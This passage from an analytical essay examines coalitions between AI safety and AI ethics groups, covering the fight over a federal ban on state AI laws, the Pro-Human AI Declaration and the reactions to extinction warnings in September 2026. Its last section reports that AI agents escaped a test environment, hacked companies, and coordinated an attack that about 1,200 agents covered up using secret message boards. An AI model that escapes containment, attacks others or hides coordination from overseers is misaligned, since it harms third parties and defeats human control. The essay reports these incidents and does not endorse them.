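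The theory fits less well in another respect. Sunstein had in mind people whose principles conflict, but these groups mostly had different interests. A nurses' union, for example, can defend its members without denying anything that songwriters believe. The one deep disagreement between safety and ethics advocates, over how likely AI is to escape human control, hardly came up. The case is therefore better evidence of how groups combine interests than of how they reconcile rival theories.

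It also runs against one of Stix and Maas's worries, that policymakers would see a divided community as a series of interest groups and take it less seriously. These allies were interest groups, and the clause's opponents in the Senate publicized the variety of their reasons.

The letters differed on whether any federal override of state laws could be acceptable, and this difference mattered later. The artists accepted that a uniform federal standard could sometimes be useful and objected to an override without one. Amodei's objection was similar. In July, by contrast, Demand Progress and its allies told Trump that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Groups that object only to an override without a federal standard may drop their opposition if Congress proposes one.

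### What 99 votes show

The Senate was far less united than the margin suggests. On 30 June, the day before the vote, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican opponent of the clause, reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was trying to save it. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws. The exemptions were meant to cover laws protecting children and artists, and concern for those groups was among the main reasons the clause was unpopular.

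Campaigners attacked the deal at once. "This new language fixes nothing," said J.B. Branch in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). Child-safety groups rejected it too. By the end of the day, Blackburn was leading the effort to remove the clause, together with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate voted at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), and Cruz himself voted to strike the clause.

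The 99 votes to strike the clause overstate the opposition to it, because its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it once the deal had collapsed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to strike, four Republicans were enough for a majority. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credits "a handful" of dissenting Republicans, who mentioned deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, a five-year ban might well have passed.

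States' rights may also explain the result. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers opposed the clause. Congress was proposing to take away some of their power, which they had reason to oppose whatever the subject. The lawmakers came from both parties and all 50 states, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. A Republican senator would presumably find it easier to side with a governor from the same party than with Demand Progress. The Senate had also tied the ban to broadband funding, which gave states a financial reason to object.

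These causes are hard to separate from the campaign. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the groups that organised the state lawmakers' letter. So the campaigners probably helped state officials speak up, while the officials gave the campaigners' case more weight with Republicans. Public opinion was favourable too. Future of Life Institute's *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* (2025) cites a poll in which 59% of voters opposed the ban, though Common Sense Media, which published the poll, was campaigning against the ban.

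### Why stopping a law is easier

To oppose the clause, each group only had to prefer things as they were. To pass a new law, the groups would need a single text that all of them preferred to things as they were. Suppose three groups score some proposals, with zero for no change:

| | Ban on state AI laws, nothing in return | Federal safety tests, state laws overridden | Federal likeness rights, state laws overridden |
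|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | −4 | +2 | −3 |
| Civil rights group | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Artists' group | −4 | −2 | +2 |

These scores are invented. All three groups can see without discussion that they oppose the first proposal. Each of the other proposals wins over one group at the expense of the other two. A politician who wants to override state laws should therefore offer something that one of the allies wants instead of proposing a bare ban.

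The groups could respond by proposing a federal law that included safety tests, likeness rights and protection from discrimination, and left state laws alone. All three might see it as an improvement. But it would give industry more provisions to oppose, and each group would have to spend effort on demands that matter little to its own members.

Congressional procedure also favours a bill's opponents. A bill must pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and opponents can defeat it at any stage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

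### Offers to parts of the alliance

In November 2025, members of Congress considered adding another ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, with little offered in return. More than 250 organisations objected, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In December, congressional leaders released the bill without the ban, and Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws that month.

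In March 2026 the White House made a better offer. Its framework for legislation would have overridden state AI rules, but it also included child-safety rules and called for a federal law against unauthorised digital copies of people. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had signed both the artists' letter and the AFL-CIO's letter in 2025, welcomed the framework, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union's statement praised the proposed protection for performers but did not endorse overriding the states, so the union had not fully changed sides. Still, Stix and Maas expected this kind of break when they called incompletely theorised agreements potentially "brittle". The parties to such agreements skip the discussion that would have revealed when each might leave.

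In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made an offer to the safety groups in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It addressed catastrophic risks and would have overridden state laws on AI *development* for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. States would have kept their power over *deployment*, meaning how people and companies use AI.

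Organisations concerned with advanced AI disagreed about the draft. LawAI, a legal think tank, called it "a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill" and wanted Congress to improve it. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the override. It argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that developers control the training data and the fine-tuning, so they are the ones who can fix a biased or dangerous model. A state that could regulate only deployment might be able to punish an employer for using a biased hiring tool but have no power over the company that built it.

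This is a good argument for an alliance because it applies equally to bias and to loss of control. Both problems begin with choices the developer makes, and both sides lose if states can't regulate those choices. But people who care most about catastrophe might still reasonably give up three years of state law for federal safety rules, if the rules in the draft were strong enough.

Most of the 2025 opposition stayed united. On 18 June, Demand Progress and more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the override. It also quotes a warning that people would be locked out of jobs and housing because the draft doesn't address discrimination. Industry groups had their own objections.

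### What each group asked for

The allies also had to say what they wanted, and mostly did so in separate letters. In spring 2026, 40 organisations, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the organisations sent the letter. In July, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats for mandatory bias testing, no override of state laws, and "disparate impact" liability, which makes organisations answerable for discriminatory results, even unintended ones.

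A third letter focused on the safety agenda. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent it to the Senate on 16 September, writing that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They said further rules on chatbots for children deserved attention, but did not mention discrimination or jobs.

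Eight of the 20 organisations had also signed the May 2025 letter, counting Demand Progress and its campaigning arm as one group. They include Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. No union signed in September, and neither did the Leadership Conference or any other major civil rights organisation. Their absence doesn't prove they objected, since the organisers may not have asked them. But the alliance that defended state laws was much broader than the group that asked for rules on advanced AI.

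The demands in these letters don't conflict. An independent auditor could test a model for both bias and dangerous behaviour, and a federal minimum would leave states free to pass the civil rights laws that the Leadership Conference wants. A joint bill therefore looks possible, but its supporters would face a harder decision if a senator offered to accept the safety tests only if the bias tests were dropped.

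On 7 October, campaigners took their demands to candidates in the midterm elections. Guardrails Action, which had joined the June letter against the Great American AI Act, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

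Two of its targets were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. In April, 14 child-safety, disability rights, watchdog and AI safety groups had asked Gomez and other Democrats to disavow the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) based that request partly on the super PAC's support for overriding state laws. Leading the Future had backed all three candidates and raised more than $140 million, over a hundred times what the Guardrails Alliance planned to spend on these races.

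In *Who we are*, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance describes a "big tent" of union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers, and progressives who have long fought corporate power. It promises to support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules". A parent can take that phrase to mean limits on chatbots, and a researcher can take it to mean tests for loss of control. Stix and Maas warned about agreements like this, in which everyone accepts a broad principle that doesn't settle any policy. The phrase may be adequate for an advertisement against a candidate, but a bill has to name the systems it covers and the tests they must pass.

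The October campaign was also politically narrower than the 2025 alliance. Progressives organised it, whereas in 2025 the Heritage Foundation, 17 Republican governors and Gebru's institute had all opposed the same clause. The governors wanted to keep their states' power to regulate AI, and they could say so without agreeing with anyone else about how to use that power.

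## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the attempt at a common message

The groups that defended state AI laws in 2025 agreed on what they wanted to stop, and the Future of Life Institute has twice tried to get an equally varied set of people to agree on what they want instead. Its superintelligence statement of October 2025 consisted of a single safety demand. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 contains 33 principles, on subjects from human control of AI to children's attachment to chatbots.

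The two texts are broad in different ways. A coalition of people unites signatories who disagree about almost everything else behind the same demand, while a coalition of issues combines its signatories' separate demands, so that each group would gain something even if the others' demands failed. A coalition of people can persuade a lawmaker that a warning isn't partisan, but a group that works on present harms has little reason to join unless the text includes its issue.

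### A single demand

On 22 October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at more than 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

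The signatories also had a broad set of fears, including mass unemployment, the loss of freedom and dignity, and the erosion of human control, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). But a ban on superintelligence would prevent only the unemployment that superintelligence itself would cause. It would not help a translator who had already lost work to existing software. The 2023 pause letter had the same mismatch between the harms it listed and its main demand. The institute had, however, widened the range of people willing to sign.

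Ambiguity may have helped the proposal attract signatories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in The Daily Beast, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading of "prohibition", but the two conditions for lifting the prohibition make it possible. The proposal was therefore open both to people who hope nobody ever builds superintelligence and to people who want to build it after enough testing.

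### Thirty-three principles

The declaration took longer to produce. Its supporters wrote it in several workshops and finished it after a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, according to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people attended and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives.

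The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings with their views because they are large and rich. In 2017 the institute had invited people from the industry, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed its list of 23 principles.

The least popular position in the declaration still won approval from 94% of attendees, or about 85 of 90 people. That is impressive agreement for a group that included both Bannon's former technology editor and the head of the Progressive Democrats of America. But the institute chose the guests, and the figure covers only positions that reached the final text. Neither Nguyen nor the institute lists any proposals that participants rejected.

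| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of chatbots for suicide risk before release; labels on AI-generated content |
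| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to remove personal data from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in the gravest cases |

The demand from October is now one of 33 principles, and its wording has barely changed. Most of the others would matter even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. If a legislature rejected the ban but required safety tests for chatbots, a parent worried about the chatbot her son uses would still have gained something. By that standard, the declaration is a genuine coalition of issues.

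Several principles also address complaints that Gebru and colleagues had made about the pause letter. The declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for developers, and says AI should not claim experiences it lacks. The preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The institute had moved somewhat closer to its critics, whether or not it had them in mind, but it did not take up their concern for the workers who filter AI systems' output.

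Supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. ControlAI and PauseAI signed too. Individual signatories include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now leads the Signal Foundation. By December 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed.

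The number of organisations that signed is a poor measure of support. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes more than a dozen names twice, and a photographer's business counts as one entry, as does a national teachers' union. The variety of the large signatories is better evidence of broad support.

### What the poll measured

In February 2026 the institute also surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online to find out whether the public agreed with the principles. In the press release, Hardin reports that 83% agreed with the most popular one, "Humanity must remain in control of AI". The second most popular, with 77% agreement, would forbid companies to "exploit children or undermine their wellbeing" by using AI to win their affection or gain a hold over them.

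The institute's fuller report doesn't support that ranking. It gives 85% for people having the authority and capacity to override AI systems, 83% for an off-switch and 78% for AI having to identify itself as artificial. The broad result is the same, but the press release is not good evidence that protecting children came second.

The wording matters more. A respondent could reject the principle about children only by saying that companies may exploit them, and the word "exploit" already implies that whatever the companies are doing is wrong. A harder question would have asked whether the government should ban AI companions for everyone under 16, including lonely teenagers who value them. The sentence about human control is also hard to oppose. Both someone who wants to halt AI development and an executive who believes the company's products are already under control can agree with it.

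Respondents also chose between two descriptions of the future. In one, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and privacy get strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the other, AI advances fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and it was the choice of 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

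This choice combines at least five popular aims, so it can't show which of them people wanted. In the institute's summary, neither description mentions the possible downsides of strict rules, which opponents would certainly raise. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead. A poll that included this argument would probably have found a smaller majority, though support of 80 to 10 could fall a long way and still be a majority.

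The question on superintelligence was more specific, and 69% agreed with prohibiting it until the scientific and public conditions were met, while 9% disagreed and 22% took neither side. This is substantial support for a drastic policy. Research by the Seismic Foundation, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. The two results are compatible because people can approve of a ban while rarely thinking about the danger it is meant to prevent.

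None of these questions measured salience. Voters who want humans in charge of AI may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices, and other polls from 2026 suggest that most do. A rough way to estimate how many votes an issue could move is:

share of voters moved = share who agree × share of those who would change their vote over it

The institute's survey found that 83% agree that humans should control AI, but it didn't measure how many would switch candidates over the issue, which is more useful for a candidate to know. If, hypothetically, 1% of those who agree would switch, that is about 0.8% of voters. If another position had only 55% support but 5% of its supporters would switch, that would be 2.75% of voters.

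An advertising campaign might change how much people care. Around the time of the declaration, the institute launched one called "Protect What's Human" and planned to spend up to $8 million on it in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states had Senate elections that November, although the institute's charitable status prevented it from backing candidates. According to the press release, the aim was to engage people who already feel AI's effects.

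The campaign was also a chance to test the messages. The institute could have run an advertisement about children in some randomly chosen towns and one that also mentioned loss of control in others, then asked residents which issues would decide their vote. Neither Hardin nor Dawn's report mentions such a test. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in concern in Michigan came from the advertisements, layoffs or other news about AI.

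### One text, several messages

The declaration's supporters promote it with quite different messages. In the institute's press release, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The campaign group Ekō opens its petition for the declaration by attacking "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". It adds that AI companies spy on people, push up energy bills and make the rich richer.

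A churchgoer and a left-wing activist could therefore sign the same declaration after reading warnings that have little in common. Varying the warnings is probably sensible, since the message tests suggest that different audiences care about different harms. Ekō's version also covers environmental harm, which ranked first in the British trial of March 2026 but appears nowhere in the 33 principles. But each organisation's supporters may expect the declaration to lead to a different law.

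Some of the same people later set up a permanent organisation. On 15 September 2026, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of groups working in technology, research, investment, philanthropy and campaigning. The coalition's five co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. Its members include AI Safety Asia, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank.

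This alliance is more like a professional network than a protest movement. Its members plan to coordinate policy work, design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and work with countries other than the United States and China. They also plan campaigns based on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". That is the right goal, but the published tests have not proved that any combination of safety and ethics messages does this. The coalition would have to test these messages itself, and its members are well placed to try different versions on their own audiences.

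### Team Human's long list and single demand

The Center for AI Safety left present harms out of its 2023 extinction statement but gave them much more space in the autumn of 2026. Its Team Human campaign recruited YouTube creators, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and subscribers don't necessarily agree with a channel's owner, so the figure indicates the campaign's possible reach rather than its support.

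On the campaign page, the organisers ask how many scams and deepfakes people will have to put up with, how many artists must compete with copies of themselves, and how many children will grow up "shaped by algorithms no parent chose". They go on to ask about undermined elections, surveillance, AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. Then they write, "We demand one thing: slow down AI." People who sign the pledge call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers want governments to track the chips used for advanced AI, and to create a watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

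A slowdown would do little about the first half of that list, though it might keep those problems from getting worse as quickly. Existing tools can produce convincing deepfakes, and a treaty on advanced chips would not remove those tools or change the videos a website recommends to a child.

Some of the creators' reasons for signing fit the demand better than others. The owner of the channel Joseph's Machines signed because AI models had escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked a real company, which is a good reason to want more time. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and slower development might well mean fewer data centres. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight AI-generated misinformation, but much of that comes from models already in use.

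Team Human has therefore assembled a coalition of people around one safety demand, although its page lists a range of issues. The organisers don't hide this, since the pledge is short and the demand is in large type. Still, an ethics campaigner could fairly suspect that the Center had listed her concerns to recruit support for someone else's remedy. Adding a second demand, such as liability for companies whose tools people use to make deepfakes, would largely address that suspicion.

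### Broad principles and awkward partners

The declaration offers more remedies, but some are vague. One principle is that society should share AI's benefits "broadly". A progressive may take that to mean higher taxes on AI companies, while a conservative may think of wages and family businesses. In the PDF edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble carries only the Future of Life Institute's name.

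Two supporters put their reservations in writing. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement that made work central to human dignity and listed eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

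Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the declaration. Her answer to the charge of vagueness, as she told Nguyen, is that people have to force the government to act, and "you start with a statement of principles". The principles on chatbot testing, labels and criminal penalties are also specific enough for a legislator to turn into clauses of a bill without much guesswork.

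But the declaration gives no guidance on whether Congress may override state AI laws, the dispute that divided many of these groups' allies. SAG-AFTRA could therefore sign it and welcome the White House framework in the same month without breaking a promise. An incompletely theorised agreement is most useful when it settles a particular decision, and the signatories had left one of the most important ones open.

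The other common worry is about signing alongside people one disagrees with. Javorsky said she kept hearing the same answer from participants, that "we will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. This is priority framing inside a coalition. It ranks AI above everything else the partners disagree about, though it doesn't rank extinction above bias. The argument will appeal to someone who thinks AI could soon end democratic debate, but it is less persuasive to a civil rights lawyer whose clients face deportation now, particularly if officials are using AI to find them.

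Weingarten gave a more practical reason for working with such partners. She said her union could press for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

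Opposition from both left and right helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, which gives this argument some support. However, the Heritage Foundation and Gebru's institute could oppose the ban in separate letters. Signing a joint declaration is a bigger commitment, because each signatory lends the others some of its reputation. No published study has measured whether Bannon's name brings in more people than it drives away. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing randomly assigned groups the same 33 principles with different lists of signatories.

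### What happened to bias

The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in any of the 33 principles, but the subject did come up at the New Orleans meeting. Richardson, a participant, describes the meeting in *Keep the Future Human* and includes communities affected by "algorithmic decisions in areas like employment and lending" in the discussion of privacy and freedom.

If a bank's software gives a woman a lower credit limit than an equally qualified man, the declaration's transparency principle means she should be able to learn why the system harmed her and who was responsible. Another principle would stop the bank from blaming the software. But the declaration has no principle against treating her worse than the man. A government could carry out the whole declaration and still leave her without a remedy, unless some other law already prohibited the discrimination.

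The alliance's breadth is the most likely reason for the omission. If the organisers of a meeting kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, ten objectors in a room of 90 could remove any one of them. Almost nobody will object to protecting children, but the American left and right disagree bitterly about what counts as discrimination and what governments should do about it. None of the organisers has given this explanation, but it fits a text whose least popular position had 94% approval.

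If this explanation is correct, the participants in New Orleans set bias aside because they wanted to include conservatives. Critics in 2023 had described a different case, in which fear of extinction pushed bias aside. That fear does not explain the omission in New Orleans, since the participants found room for monopolies, privacy and chatbot addiction. An alliance between safety and ethics groups alone could easily have included a principle on discrimination.

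By April 2026, some of the best-known organisations concerned with bias had not signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the ACLU and the privacy group EPIC. None of the four appears to have said publicly why. The ACLU and EPIC at least knew about the declaration, because the meeting's website lists staff from both as participants, beside a draft of the text.

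An absence from the April list was not necessarily a protest. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety also sent staff to New Orleans, but neither was on the list. Large organisations can take months to approve a joint statement, and some avoid them. Whittaker signed as an individual, and two organisations that work on present harms, TechEquity and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also signed.

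There are also general grounds for suspicion. *Stanford, are you awake?*, a statement by critics of AI at Stanford University, objects that money from AI labs, technology companies and effective altruist groups directs attention towards speculative risks and away from AI's material consequences. The Future of Life Institute removed part of that problem by keeping companies out of the meeting. But it still chose the guests, wrote the preamble and ran the advertising, so a group focused on bias would have been joining a campaign led by a safety organisation.

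The declaration's supporters have raised discrimination elsewhere. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's separate statement warns of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asks lawmakers to protect workers' civil rights. The Future of Life Institute signed the labour-led letter to Congress, in which the Economic Policy Institute and its partners warned that employers' use of AI could put workers at risk of discrimination. Demand Progress, which sent an adviser to New Orleans, holds that everyone worried about AI is on the same side and that the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" is counterproductive for both.

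These are signs of good will, but a lawmaker who reads only the declaration won't see them. The institute could test how the omission affects support by proposing a thirty-fourth principle, against discriminatory decisions by AI systems, and seeing which signatories object and which absent organisations join.

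## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the divided response

The Future of Life Institute had kept AI companies out of the meeting that shaped its declaration, but the extinction warnings of September 2026 came from inside those companies, first from researchers and within days from chief executives. Critics repeated many of their objections from 2023. But several campaigners and writers who disliked the industry now accepted that the danger might be real, which makes it easier to see what people disagreed about.

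### From a resignation to the White House

The warnings followed a summer of security incidents. First, in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped and attacked a technology company called Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies, according to Futrelle (2026) in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for The Nation. Outside investigators, Futrelle adds, reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had planned the Hugging Face attack together and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built.

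Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put his audience at 100 million people. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported more than 150 million views by 10 September. One person can account for several views, so the view count doesn't show how many people read the post or believed it.

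Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, but only about four months at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have fully owned his shares. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

Colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term",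 according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

That weekend Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly behaved group of agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

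His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Much of the debate that followed was about a "pause", which Amodei had not proposed. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023. He thought models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, so studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

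Three weeks of extinction warnings led to voluntary safety standards, which President Trump and AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes Trump's promise at the event that the United States would keep its "very big lead".

### What the warnings were said to hide

Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead the criticism of the 2023 pause letter, thought the new warnings were about who would control AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

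She developed the argument in November in a podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She hears a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. His reply is a simple form of priority framing because it ranks dangers by whether anyone would survive them.

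Gebru's October interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), ran under a headline urging readers not to let "models out of control" become an excuse for companies to escape responsibility. In 2023 she and her co-authors had made a similar complaint about the phrase "digital minds". The complaint mattered more in practice by 2026, when agents had broken into real companies and somebody might have to pay for the damage. But warnings can also make liability harder to escape, because a company that has publicly said its agents could attack strangers will struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't have foreseen such an attack.

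Natasha Lennard (2026) made the distraction argument most directly, in her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She declined to guess whether the executives were sincere. Whatever they believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She pointed to data centres, AI in classrooms and AI used in war. She found the timing suspicious because the executives spoke just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI.

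Her point about timing also counts against the stronger versions of the distraction hypothesis. Executives had been talking about extinction since at least 2023, and opposition to data centres had grown anyway. The new warnings might still have diverted some of that opposition, but Lennard was writing six days after Coxon's resignation, too early for anyone to know.

Branko Marcetic accepted more of the warning. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), he wrote that people should worry about rogue agents and a future superintelligence, but that the argument over extinction was in many ways beside the point because AI was already doing immense harm. His main example, from a CNN report, was an American military analyst who had used a chatbot to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot added nonexistent parts for a nuclear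 weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials realised the mistake.

Marcetic also blamed AI for its part in the American strike that killed Iranian schoolgirls. According to the reporting he cited, military staff cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes and assumed that Palantir's Maven software would catch any errors. His other examples included Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza and students who hand their thinking over to chatbots.

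The incident with the ship makes it hard to separate present harms from extinction risk. Marcetic says that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the species. In that case, a faulty chatbot far short of superintelligence would have contributed to an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described a similar route in 2022. Marcetic's complaint is about which route to disaster gets attention.

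The critics' examples had changed since 2023, when replies to the open letters concentrated on exploited workers, artists whose work companies had taken, synthetic media, unfair loan decisions and predictive policing. Lennard and Marcetic led with war, data centres and education. These subjects are closer to what moves the public, judging by the British trial in which environmental harm came first. But biased lending is no more prominent in their articles than in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Present harms sometimes lose attention to other present harms rather than to extinction risk.

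### The warning as a sales pitch

Some critics went further and argued that the warnings were advertising. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) described the threat as hype that misdirects both opposition and regulation.

Richard Seymour gave the fullest version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrowed the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A technology that could destroy humanity sounds important enough to deserve enormous investment. The danger also gives conscientious people a reason to build it, because someone worse will build it if they don't. Seymour thought Coxon and Hubinger believed everything they said but were wrong.

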